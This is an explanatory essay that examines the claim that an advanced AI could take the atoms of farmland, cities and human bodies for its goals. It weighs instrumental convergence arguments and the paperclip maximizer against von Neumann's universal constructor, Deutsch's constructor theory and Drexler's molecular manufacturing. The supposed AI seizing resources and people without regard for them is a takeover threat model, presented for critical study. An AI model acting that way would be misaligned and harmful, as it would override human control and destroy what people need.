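# Can Any Matter Be Turned to Any Use? Molecular Manufacturing and the Claim That Atoms Are Interchangeable

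## The claim that an AI could use any atoms

Many warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) include the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could take the atoms in almost anything, including farmland, cities and human bodies, and turn them into whatever served its purposes. It could do this without hating anyone, if it had a goal that more material would help it reach and no reason to leave other people's material alone. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to produce as many paperclips as possible, and which therefore has a use for the whole planet.

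The claim draws on two bodies of work. Theorists of AI, chiefly the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explained why an AI would seek matter of any kind. The engineer K. Eric Drexler and other advocates of molecular manufacturing described a possible way to use it, with devices that build products by mechanically guiding molecules to chosen places. Most of the AI literature calls this molecular nanotechnology. The AI claim depends heavily on Drexler's machines, which is easy to miss because its best-known version is a single sentence.

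The reasoning about goals is called instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some instrumental goals improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a purely mathematical goal can create a demand for matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recall the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved at the time, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers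 for the search.

### From an email list to a thesis

An early form of the claim appeared on an email list in March 1999. Billy Brown, a contributor, had written that a superhuman AI would quickly move beyond nanotechnology to something more exotic, and would hardly care about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom replied in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that if the AI would be even slightly better off with the atoms, everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical. He argued only about the AI's motive, since Brown had already granted it the nanotechnology to use the atoms.

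Brown (1999) objected that an AI would not bother to move bulk matter. An AI with moderately advanced nanotechnology could convert a few cubic metres of matter into a computer within hours, and would probably do so. Brown thought its mind would then run 10<sup>12</sup> times faster than a human one, so that a day of digging would last about 2.7 billion subjective years and seem unbearably slow. The AI would rather leave for somewhere with more extreme physics, such as the surface of a neutron star. The objection is weaker than the speed difference makes it look, because a slow project is little burden to a fast mind if machines can dig while it attends to something else.

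Omohundro gave the claim its general form in a series of talks and papers. At the Singularity Summit in September 2007, Omohundro (2007) named four resources that every physical or computational task uses: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work. He described a rational AI as a device for converting those resources into "expected utility", the value of the possible outcomes by the AI's own standard, weighted by their probabilities. Having more of these resources helps an AI achieve almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the conference paper that made the argument famous, appeared in print in 2008 and used the word "drives" for tendencies that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) restated the argument and predicted that autonomous systems would try to make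 "every joule of energy, every atom" count.

Omohundro treated advanced technology as a result of all this, not a condition for it. The abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists atomically precise physical structures among the consequences of the drive to efficiency, the pressure to get more out of the same resources. In the Summit talk he added that an AI would have this drive even if nanotechnology did not yet exist. But a reason to develop a technology does not give an AI the ability to develop it, so that ability needs separate support. Speaking to a nanotechnology audience that November, Omohundro (2007) predicted that whichever came first, AI or nanotechnology, would bring the other within a few years, because an AI could solve the last engineering problems. That assumes intelligence can solve those problems quickly.

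The sentence most people remember comes from Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but your body consists of atoms that it "can use for something else". Just before this, he sketches how a very fast AI might learn to predict how proteins fold, use custom-made proteins to build simple molecular machinery, and reach molecular nanotechnology in about a week. He calls the goal "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the world at large scale and high speed, and says nanotechnology fits because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. In his account, only an AI that already has nanotechnology, or perhaps some other equally fast infrastructure, could rearrange the solar system. He does not say that ordinary factories would be enough.

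The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted a later version in order to answer it. In that version, the paperclip maximizer can make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost". The emphasis has shifted from what the AI can do to what it would give up by leaving you alive.

Bostrom's 2012 paper makes the most careful of these statements, and makes it explicitly conditional on technology. He writes that the value of resources depends on how an agent can use them, which depends on the available technology. "With mature technology", basic resources such as space, time, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. An AI could turn them into life, into computers that let it think faster or for longer, or into backup systems and defences. Fetching more material from space also becomes easier as technology matures, until a single self-reproducing probe could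 be enough to settle a large part of the observable universe. Without the condition of mature technology, the passage doesn't imply that matter in general is useful to nearly everyone. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom says that a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to perfect its technology, and gives molecular nanotechnology or some still more capable manufacturing method as an example. He therefore expects such an AI to work towards mature technology, but he does not argue that it would succeed by any particular date.

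The mathematics has the same shape. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, with region *i* in state *s<sub>i</sub>*, and give the agent a total utility that is a sum over regions:

$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to a region when *U<sub>i</sub>* has the same value whatever happens there, even if people live in it. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that may borrow resources but never uses them up, and that yields some new ones, much as a solar panel generates more energy than it took to make. If the agent would otherwise leave the region alone, and the cheap lunch needs only resources that its other plans leave idle, then adding the cheap lunch cannot lower the agent's utility, and the new resources may allow better actions elsewhere. Such an agent has no reason to spare the region and often has some reason to strip it. The model treats technology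 as another resource, which the agent must have before it can make certain conversions. The paper describes what a powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it". The proof therefore supports the part of the claim about motives but assumes the part about conversion.

### Three meanings of "interchangeable"

The claim that atoms are interchangeable can mean that physics allows one lot of matter to become another, that a given technology can do the conversion, or that the conversion is worth the resources it takes. People easily shift between these meanings, so it helps to consider a single example, such as whether a tonne of granite could become computer chips.

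Physically, the claim is true up to a limit. Silicon atoms are almost perfectly interchangeable, so one from granite would work in a chip as well as one from anywhere else. But chemical reactions can't turn one element into another. They make and break bonds, which involve an atom's outer electrons, and don't change the number of protons in its nucleus, which determines the element. A chemical process therefore ends with as much silicon as it started with. Changing the number of protons takes nuclear reactions, which work at far higher energies.

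A tonne of granite contains nearly half a tonne of oxygen, about 330 kilograms of silicon, some 75 kilograms of aluminium, and smaller amounts of other elements. If nothing were wasted, the silicon would make roughly 2,500 of the 30-centimetre wafers on which manufacturers build chips. But the granite contains only about ten grams of copper, and wiring that many wafers would take a kilogram or more. So the granite could not become a tonne of chips, and even the chips its silicon could make would need copper from elsewhere. The paperclip maximizer would face the same limit, since an adult body contains about four grams of iron, enough for a handful of paperclips.

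Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that brought molecular manufacturing to a wide public, opens with pairs such as coal and diamonds, or sand and computer chips, to show how much depends on the arrangement of atoms. Coal is mostly carbon and diamond is carbon, so turning coal into diamond is almost entirely a matter of rearrangement. Making chips from sand also requires removing most of the oxygen, which makes up more than half the mass of pure quartz sand.

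Whether anyone can actually carry out the conversion depends on their tools. A Roman quarryman could turn the granite into blocks and gravel. Modern industry could turn some of it into chips, with difficulty. Chip makers normally start from quartz, which is nearly pure silicon dioxide. They heat it with carbon in an electric furnace to remove the oxygen, purify the silicon by converting it to a gaseous compound, and grow it into a single crystal. To use granite, they would first have to separate the quartz grains from the feldspar and mica around them, and much of the rock's silicon is in the feldspar, combined with aluminium and oxygen.

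Molecular manufacturing might enormously widen the range of products, but Drexler, its leading advocate, does not say that it would turn anything into anything. Self-Aware Systems' *Self-Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (2007), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave at Stanford, includes an exchange between the two on this point. Omohundro described a tabletop machine from Drexler's technical work that would make a wide range of products, including copies of itself, at about a dollar per kilogram. He had also said that with atomically precise models there was in principle no lower limit to the heat released in taking things apart and building others. Drexler interrupted from the audience to say that the device could do "a limited class of things, and certainly not reversibly", though the class of useful systems it could build was very broad. Notes of a conversation with him published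 by Open Philanthropy (2015) also record him as saying that atomically precise manufacturing does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

A machine that can make many things from one feedstock (the prepared raw material that a process accepts) cannot necessarily use every kind of matter. The machine in the Stanford talk runs on acetone and air, which supply carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but no silicon. It could not use a tonne of granite until some other process had broken the rock down, and even then it would have little use for most of the result.

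Chip makers could use granite, but they use quartz because it is cheaper to work with. An AI that maximized something would face the same kind of comparison. The opportunity cost in the 2016 version counts the paperclips that the AI gives up by leaving you alone. A full account would also subtract the energy, time and equipment that the conversion uses up, along with whatever else those could have produced. Bostrom's "however slightly" of 1999 is right only if it refers to the benefit left after this subtraction. An AI with an open-ended goal and plenty of time might still use the granite after it ran out of quartz. For such an AI, the resources needed for conversion would determine the order in which it takes things, and perhaps how long people have, more than whether it takes them.

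### The inference in premises

Put together, the argument runs like this.

1. For most of the final goals that an advanced AI might have, more matter and energy in usable form would help it succeed.
2. The AI's goals give little or no weight to leaving in place the matter that people need or consist of.
3. The AI has, or can develop, the technology to convert matter of nearly any kind into things that are useful to it.
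4. After the cost of conversion, and compared with the other matter within reach, the matter that people need or consist of is still worth taking.
5. Nobody can stop the AI, or make the taking cost it more than the matter is worth.
6. So the AI would take the matter that people need or consist of.

Instrumental convergence supports only the opening premise. The premise about indifference has also been disputed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, who argued that intelligent systems would behave ethically because they benefit from cooperation and trade. They reply that agents in their model trade only while trade brings in more than force or other means would, so the outcome depends on the balance of power. They also cite Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. His objection is about whether what humans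 have is worth taking, and it has some force for human bodies. Everyone alive weighs perhaps 400 million tonnes in total, less than the world's coal mines produce in a month, and bodies consist mostly of common elements. The objection is much weaker for farmland, fresh water, rich ores and power stations, which are scarce in the places where people use them.

Only the premise about conversion seems to require molecular manufacturing, and it could be replaced with the weaker premise that the AI can use, through familiar kinds of mines, smelters, power plants and factories, the resources that already serve many purposes today. The conclusion would then no longer cover all atoms. It would still cover electricity, land, metals and computing hardware, but it would exclude granite hillsides, at least for a long while, and human bodies. The weaker premise also makes the premise about cost harder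 to defend, since, as Bostrom grants, agents without cheap means of conversion may often find that acquiring more resources is not worth the investment.

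## What a universal constructor can and cannot build

The idea that one machine could build almost anything is older than Drexler's work. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a single machine could in principle make any product in a very large class, including a copy of itself, if it had instructions and a supply of suitable parts. People now call such a machine a universal constructor. Von Neumann did not show that a machine could turn a hillside into whatever its owner wanted, and he was open about what he had left out.

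### A builder, a copier and a controller

Von Neumann started from a puzzle about complexity. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. A machine that builds another would seem to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry out that description, so each generation ought to be simpler than the one before. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones.

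In his September 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann answered the puzzle with an imaginary machine made of three components. He developed it in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 and in a manuscript he never finished. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the machine's design and edited the lectures and manuscript for the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966).

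Component A is a builder. Given φ(X), a coded description of some machine X, it collects parts and assembles X. Component B is a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it. Component C is a controller, which switches A and B on in the right order. When the combined machine receives φ(X), the 1949 version works like this:

1. C starts B, which turns the description into two copies.
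2. C starts A, which builds X and uses up one of the copies as it goes.
3. C attaches the remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

X can be any machine that A is able to build, so von Neumann chose A+B+C itself:

$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)\;\longrightarrow\;(A+B+C)\;+\;\big[(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)\big]$$

The offspring, in the square brackets, has everything its parent had at the start and can repeat the process. The parent has used up its description, but Burks points out that parent and offspring would each end up with one if B made three copies. The construction is not circular, because A, B and C have to work for every X, and their design is complete before anyone picks a particular X.

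The machine has to both follow the description and copy it. If it only followed the description, the offspring would have all three components but no instructions, and could not reproduce. Having φ describe itself as well doesn't help, because φ would then have to contain a description of φ, which would contain another, and so on without end. Copying avoids this regress because B can duplicate a string of symbols without interpreting them. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, treats this double use as the fundamental feature of the design. Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect a working machine and copy it directly. He thought this would very likely fail, because the inspection would set off parts of the working machine and change it, whereas a description stays the same while it is read.

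A small addition lets the constructor build other machines as well as copies of itself. If the description covers A+B+C+D, where D is any other machine that A can build, the constructor produces a copy of itself and a D. For an AI that wanted paperclips, D would be a machine that makes them. A random change to the D part of the description passes to later generations, while a change to the parts for A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, stresses that von Neumann was looking for the logical requirements for evolution, and that he knew of simpler ways for a machine just to copy itself.

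### The sea of parts and the grid

Von Neumann first pictured the constructor floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks called this the kinematic model, because it deals with movement and contact but ignores force and energy. The parts would come in about a dozen kinds, eight of which Burks reconstructed from the notes and memories of people who heard von Neumann speak in June 1948. Four handled signals, and the others were a rigid bar, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. The constructor would use simple tests to identify the parts it bumped into. A bar would not transmit a signal, for example, and a muscle would contract. A chain of bars would store the description, with a side bar at a joint for a one and none for a zero.

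In this model, the machine makes things by finding finished parts and joining them. Nobody has to smelt the metal for the bars or work out what the muscles consist of. Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that taking the parts as given had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He did this because starting from atoms would have left him stuck in chemistry before he reached the question of organisation, and if he had started from parts as capable as living things, he would have assumed the answer. An AI in front of a granite hillside, unlike von Neumann's machine, has plenty of matter but no parts.

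The grid model removed even more of the physics. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that self-reproduction would be easier to treat rigorously on a grid of cells. The version von Neumann worked on in 1952 and 1953 uses an endless sheet of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of the four cells that share an edge with it. One state is blank. Sixteen pass signals along in one of four directions, four combine or split signals, and eight are temporary states, each lasting one step, that occur while a blank cell is turning into a working one.

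The constructor builds by extending an arm of cells into a blank region and sending signals along it that change the cells there into the required states. The description it follows gives the position, width and height of a rectangle, then a state for each cell inside it. Any permitted pattern can therefore be written as a list of numbers, and one machine can follow any such list. The only raw material is blank cells, which never run out.

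Even on the grid, the constructor can build only quiescent assemblies, in which no cell is carrying a signal when construction ends. As Pesavento defines it in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, the machine reads the description of any such assembly from a tape, builds it in blank space, and then activates it with a starting signal. The rule limits the finished assembly to ten of the 29 cell states, but without it, the finished half of a machine could start running and wreck the other half. When Burks completed the design, he wanted a component that would let two signal paths cross, but it contained five small clocks that had to be running from the start. The constructor couldn't build this directly, so Burks had it build a quiescent version, along with extra devices to start the clocks afterwards.

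Pesavento, working with Renato Nobili, got a machine of this kind running on a computer in 1995, with three extra states that make it easier for signals to cross. Its description took up about 145,000 cells, more than twenty times as many as the machine itself, and one reproduction took about 63 billion steps. Most of those steps are spent waiting for signals to travel. The machine reads its tape through a loop of cells that it extends along the tape, and each symbol requires a round trip, so the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the description's length. Von Neumann's proof concerns only whether the machine finishes, so the running time doesn't affect it. He wrote that he could not show his constructions to be the best possible in any sense.

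### Universal for what?

A constructor is therefore universal only for a particular class of products and set of parts. For every product in the class, there must be a finite description that makes the constructor build it when it has enough of the parts. The same machine may not be universal for a different class or set. The ribosome, the part of a living cell that makes proteins, can build an enormous range of proteins but needs ready-made amino acids.

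A universal constructor also can't necessarily build a copy of itself. A passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes this point and adds that von Neumann obscured the difficulty by considering only machines that start out quiescent. The passage also calls universality "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself. A self-copying machine might make nothing else useful, and a very versatile one might be unable to make its own most difficult component. An AI that wanted to use all kinds of matter would need versatility, and if it also wanted to grow quickly, it would need self-copying. Evidence that one of these abilities is feasible doesn't show that the other is.

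People may expect more from the word "universal" because of what it means in computing. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one machine, given the right program, can do the work of any other machine of the type he had defined. Researchers have since found no kind of computer that can compute anything more, and the Church–Turing thesis holds that there is none. Nobody has established an equivalent for building things. *The varieties of material existence*, a set of speculative notes on what people could make from electrons, protons and neutrons, raises the question of what the equivalent would be but does not answer it. The notes also contain a very strong version of the claim that atoms are interchangeable: "with good enough tweezers and a lot of patience", someone could reassemble a human being into an iPhone or a black hole. Von Neumann's proof does not cover the equipment or time this would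 take.

### Possible and impossible tasks

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a much wider definition, under which a universal constructor could cause any transformation that physical law allows. The definition belongs to a general approach to physics that Deutsch set out in *Constructor Theory* (2012) as an alternative to predicting what will happen from starting conditions and laws of motion. The theory's laws would specify which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. According to *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014), its basic principle is that all other laws of physics can be expressed in this form.

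Deutsch's analysis is based on tasks. A task lists starting states for a physical system and the permitted results for each. A constructor is anything that can bring about those results and remain able to do so again. Catalysts and car factories come close, although real ones make errors and wear out. Because the ability has to last, a task must specify all its inputs. A machine that stops when its battery runs down is not a constructor for its task, but it may be one for a different task whose inputs include charged batteries. Similarly, turning the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models is a task only if the specification includes the energy source and the waste.

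A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise it is impossible. Deutsch argues that every transformation is therefore either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If some transformation could never happen, whatever anyone learned, that fact would itself be a law of nature forbidding it. If no law forbids a transformation, the only obstacles are local ones, such as a lack of knowledge or wealth.

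This argument is stronger than it may look, but it works partly because Deutsch counts so much as a law of nature. He includes laws that emerge only at large scales, such as the second law of thermodynamics. A permanent obstacle arising from the way complicated machines behave would also count, even if nobody had yet written it down. So the argument doesn't show that a proposed machine is possible just because nothing in today's physics textbooks rules it out. Deutsch lists molecular assemblers among the disputes in which, he thinks, people have relied more on intuition than on science.

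His collaborator Chiara Marletto used the framework to revisit von Neumann's design. In *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014), she objected that the grid model had lost its connection with actual physics, so it could not show that accurate self-reproduction is compatible with the laws that govern real matter. She assumed laws that don't have the design of organisms built into them, and raw materials no more elaborate than water, light, simple catalysts and small molecules. Under those conditions, she argued, anything that reliably makes a complicated product must contain a digital recipe and general-purpose equipment that carries it out in small steps. The equipment wears out, so something has to rebuild it, and the recipe lasts only if the system copies it blindly, one unit at a time. Von Neumann had shown that his combination of copying and building would work, and Marletto's argument makes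 it necessary for accurate self-reproduction. Scanning an object and reproducing the result would not be accurate enough, because without a recipe there is no standard for telling which differences are errors. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) proposes experiments on one of the central claims here, that life persists because of knowledge held in physical constructors.

Marletto's result is closer to the real world than von Neumann's because it starts from simple raw materials instead of finished parts. However, it requires enough time and energy, and the argument includes no figure for either.

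### From "not forbidden" to "available"

Deutsch applied the dichotomy to people in *The Beginning of Infinity*, a popular book from 2011 in which he described them as universal constructors. Other species depend on the abilities that evolution has given them, but people can create explanations, and there is no fixed limit to what explanations can cover. If every transformation that the laws of nature allow is achievable with the right knowledge, then people can learn to make what they need from almost any matter. Even intergalactic space would do, because a cube of it the size of the solar system contains more than a billion tonnes of matter, mostly hydrogen, which people could in principle turn into heavier elements.

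A year later, in *Constructor Theory*, he took back the label. He guessed that neither a human being nor the whole of civilisation comes close to being a universal constructor, because nobody can program us to carry out arbitrary instructions indefinitely, since we may not want to. He still presumed that people could build one. The revision makes little difference to the claim about matter, since an AI with its own goals would fail the definition for the same reason and might also be able to build a universal constructor.

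There is a good case that all matter is available to a capable enough optimizer. An AI that can create knowledge faces no permanent obstacle to anything physics allows. Deutsch conjectures that any network of possible tasks is a possible task, so if mining, separating and assembling are each possible, turning a hillside into a computer would be too. The resources needed to get started may also matter little in the long run. By Deutsch's definition, programming a constructor for a new task takes a fixed amount, however often it then repeats the task, and an AI with a long future could spread that amount over an enormous output. He also expects that once universal constructors exist, wealth will consist almost entirely of knowledge.

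But performing a task, in Deutsch's sense, doesn't include making the constructor or obtaining the resources. He calls a task that includes these steps "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who ordered the Israelites to find their own materials for making bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Any real AI would face pharaonic tasks, and collecting hydrogen from intergalactic space shows how hard they can be. At the density Deutsch's figure implies, a square scoop 1,000 kilometres on each side, moving at nearly the speed of light, would gather only about 13 kilograms a year. Bigger scoops or magnetic fields would gather more, but something would have to build and power them first.

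The resources used each time a task is performed don't shrink with repetition. Constructor theory can account for them if the task specifies them. Deutsch's example is making a given mass of gold from hydrogen with a limited amount of energy. With no hydrogen, a kilogram of gold would need at least 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which a one-gigawatt power station takes nearly three years to produce. Deutsch presumed that no constructor could get close to such a limit. On a graph of available hydrogen against available energy, the boundary between possible and impossible tasks shows the least energy needed for each amount of hydrogen.

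The book's version of the dichotomy also covers transformations within a given time and with given resources. This answers the objection that the principle ignores those limits, but leaves it of little use in arguments about AI. It may be possible to turn a piece of granite into computers, but impossible to do so within ten years and with less energy than starting from quartz would take. Knowing that every task is either possible or impossible doesn't tell us whether either of these is possible. Physicists can already turn lead into gold, but collisions at the CERN laboratory near Geneva produced only about 29 trillionths of a gram of it between 2015 and 2018.

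"With the right knowledge" also does not imply a date. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) states that "possible" does not mean that something happens sometimes, or at all. Freitas and Merkle move from an argument about possibility to a forecast. They argue, reasonably, that one workable design is enough to prove that molecular assemblers (Drexler's proposed programmable building devices) are feasible, while a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every design. They then forecast the first molecular assembler or nanofactory from the 45 years between the first large-scale replicator that people operated by hand, in 1957, and the first fully automatic one, in 2002. The first hand-assembled microscopic replicators were amoebas that biologists put together from parts of other amoebas in 1970 and 1974, so adding 45 years gave 2015 to 2019. Nobody built an assembler or nanofactory in those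 years. Freitas and Merkle could blame a lack of money, since they had written that the schedule depended far more on budgets than on technical difficulty, but Deutsch's principle sets aside local obstacles such as budgets. A very capable AI might do the research much faster than people have, but how much faster depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, and no principle about possible tasks settles that.

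Deutsch also leaves open how small a universal constructor could be. He suggests that if the smallest one is about the size of molecules, it may become central to nanotechnology. If it has to be much larger, nanotechnology that can make general use of matter will always depend on large machines to control and support it.

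## How molecular manufacturing is supposed to work

Two decades before Deutsch wondered how small a universal constructor could be, Drexler designed molecular machines about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. They would make many different products, but only from a few ingredients.

### From proteins to diamond

Living cells already contain machines that build things to exact atomic specifications, and Drexler's first proposal was to copy them. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) matched the parts of ordinary machinery with molecules that do similar jobs in living things. Collagen serves as cable, the flagellum that drives a swimming bacterium has a motor and a drive shaft, and the genetic system stores and reads programs. Engineers who could design proteins could build their own molecular machines, including arms that position tools with atomic precision.

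Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein would fold, so designing new ones looked hopeless. Drexler argued that designers have an easier task than scientists, because they need only some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences. If only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, designers would still have 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from. He was right that designers had the easier task, and protein design is now routine laboratory work.

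Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures, which limits the chemistry they can do. Drexler therefore proposed using them to build a second generation of machines from compact solids, with strong bonds in all three dimensions. These could work in a vacuum, with chemicals far too reactive to use in water, but nobody has yet used protein machines to build them.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler named the programmable device an assembler. The Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a short summary from an organisation he co-founded, quotes his claim that assemblers would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". The book's assemblers would also copy themselves. Drexler recalled in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006) that he had explained at the time why sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials, but popular versions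 of the idea left out that condition.

He later decided that tiny self-copying machines were needlessly complicated. *Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead describes fixed machinery in a desktop-sized box. The machinery would build mainly with what Drexler calls diamondoid materials, stiff solids with dense networks of strong bonds like those in diamond.

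### Position instead of chance

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing reagents in a liquid, where heat keeps the molecules moving until suitable ones collide at the right angle and with enough energy. They can control the temperature and the ingredients but not the individual collisions, so they need reagents that react at only one place on a molecule. They consider a reaction good if 90 per cent of the material reacts as intended. In a 1995 paper, Drexler calculated that 200 such reactions in a row would turn a tonne of starting material into less than a thousandth of a gram of product.

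Self-assembly also relies on random motion, but the shapes of the parts determine the result. About 55 proteins and a few RNA molecules will join into a working bacterial ribosome in a test tube. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that the US Congress requested, points out that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. The more parts a product has, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong, and with enough parts hardly any of the products work.

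Chip makers use lithography. They project a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, develop the coating, and etch away the silicon it no longer protects. They can design almost any pattern this way, but even the finest features are dozens of atoms across, and the process does not control where each atom ends up.

In mechanosynthesis, a machine controls where a reaction happens by holding the reactants there. If two bonds in a large molecule are chemically identical, a dissolved reagent would attack either one, but a machine can target one by its position. It can also push the reactants together. A force of one nanonewton acting over a tenth of a nanometre does about 10<sup>-19</sup> joules of work, which is 24 times the typical thermal energy *kT* at room temperature. If all of that work went into getting the reactants over the energy barrier, the reaction would run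 about 30 billion times faster.

### One reaction

Suppose an arm is adding a small carbon fragment to a growing piece of diamond. Hydrogen atoms cover the surface and keep it from reacting with whatever touches it. A tool first pulls off the hydrogen at the chosen site, leaving a carbon atom with an unused bond.

The arm then brings up another tool with the fragment on its tip. The fragment is highly reactive, so the work has to take place in a vacuum or some other inert space, where the fragment can't react with a stray molecule. The arm presses the tip against the site and holds it still until thermal vibration carries the reactants over the remaining energy barrier and a new bond forms.

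Next the arm pulls the tool away. The fragment will reliably stay on the diamond only if it binds more strongly to the diamond than to the tool. To keep the chance of failure below 10<sup>-15</sup> at room temperature, the difference in binding energy has to be about 86 kilojoules per mole, roughly a quarter of the strength of a single carbon–carbon bond. Each kind of reaction needs a tool that binds its fragment strongly enough to carry it but weakly enough to release it. Whether such tools are possible became a main point in the dispute over assemblers.

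The tool is now empty. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler comparing it to a single-shot stapler, which the arm has to replace after each use. In his description, the arm draws the spent tool down a tube through its middle and receives a loaded one the same way. Other devices attach a new fragment to the spent tool. The whole cycle would take about a millionth of a second, about as long as a fast enzyme takes for one reaction.

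Devices that Drexler calls molecular mills would do most of the work in a factory, without arms. In a mill, tools ride on a moving belt that presses them against workpieces on another belt and then carries them back for recharging. A mill repeats a fixed operation, so it can be simpler than an arm but can make only one kind of block. To make a variety of products, the factory would use many different mills, and arms that assemble the blocks in different ways.

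### Why stiffness sets the error rate

At room temperature everything vibrates, including the arm. If a spring of stiffness *k<sub>s</sub>* holds the tip in place, the spread σ of its position around the target is given by

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{kT}{k_s}$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, *kT* is 4.14 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. For a stiffness of 5 newtons per metre, σ² is 8.3 × 10<sup>-22</sup> square metres, so σ is 0.029 nanometres.

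On one common face of a diamond crystal, neighbouring bonding sites are 0.25 nanometres apart. The tip's position follows a bell curve, so its chance of being at a neighbouring site, relative to its chance of being at the target, is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{k_s d^2}{2kT}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance between the sites. Stiffness appears in the exponent, so small changes in it have enormous effects:

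| Stiffness (N/m) | Spread σ (nm) | Relative chance of reacting at one neighbouring site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.041 | 6 in a billion |
| 5 | 0.029 | 4 × 10<sup>-17</sup> |
| 10 | 0.020 | 2 × 10<sup>-33</sup> |

Drexler's 1995 paper puts the chance of a misplaced reaction below 10<sup>-15</sup> at any stiffness above 5 newtons per metre, and he expected the arms' stiffness to exceed 10. Cooling the machine would reduce errors just as stiffening it would, since the exponent in the error probability depends on the ratio of stiffness to temperature.

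Diamond is stiff enough for the job, since a cube one nanometre across resists shearing with a stiffness of about 500 newtons per metre. The weak points are the joints and the single bonds. A carbon–carbon bond resists sideways bending with only about 30 newtons per metre, and the give in each part between the arm's base and the workpiece adds up. If an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre holds its fragment by one such bond and presses it against an atom held in place by another, the combined stiffness is only 6 newtons per metre. For atoms in contact without a chemical bond, Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives about 0.1 newtons per metre. At body temperature, a tool that merely rested in its socket would therefore have a positional spread of 0.2 nanometres, nearly the whole distance between sites, which would make it useless.

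Early machines could avoid the problem by using larger parts. In slides for a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) calculated that if errors occur only when the tip is a full nanometre off target, a stiffness of 0.25 is enough. The machine's tip would activate a chosen site, and blocks floating in the surrounding liquid would attach there, so the machine would not need to carry them. The cycle would then repeat with other kinds of block.

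Even at an error rate of 10<sup>-15</sup>, a large object would contain many errors. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, so if each operation placed one atom, about 50 billion would be in the wrong place. That is about one error per cube of diamond 18 micrometres across, which a design with some spare parts could tolerate. Smaller machines can tolerate much higher error rates. *Nanosystems* also describes a minimal assembler of about 20 million atoms, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that this assembler could tolerate an error rate of 10<sup>-8</sup>. At one atom per operation, about four in five assemblers would then have no errors.

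The formula comes from standard physics, and nobody seriously disputes it, but it only predicts where the fragment will be. The fragment could still bond in the wrong way at the right site, or the surface could rearrange. The chance of either depends on the chemistry of the particular reaction.

### The example system

*Nanosystems* combines these parts into an example system that weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour, in objects up to about 20 centimetres across. It takes in a solution of small organic molecules, sorts and orients them, and passes them to the mills. The mills make blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and one micrometre wide, and arms join these into larger and larger pieces. There are ten stages, each with bigger and slower machines than the one before. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the system could copy itself in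 about an hour if it could make all its own components.

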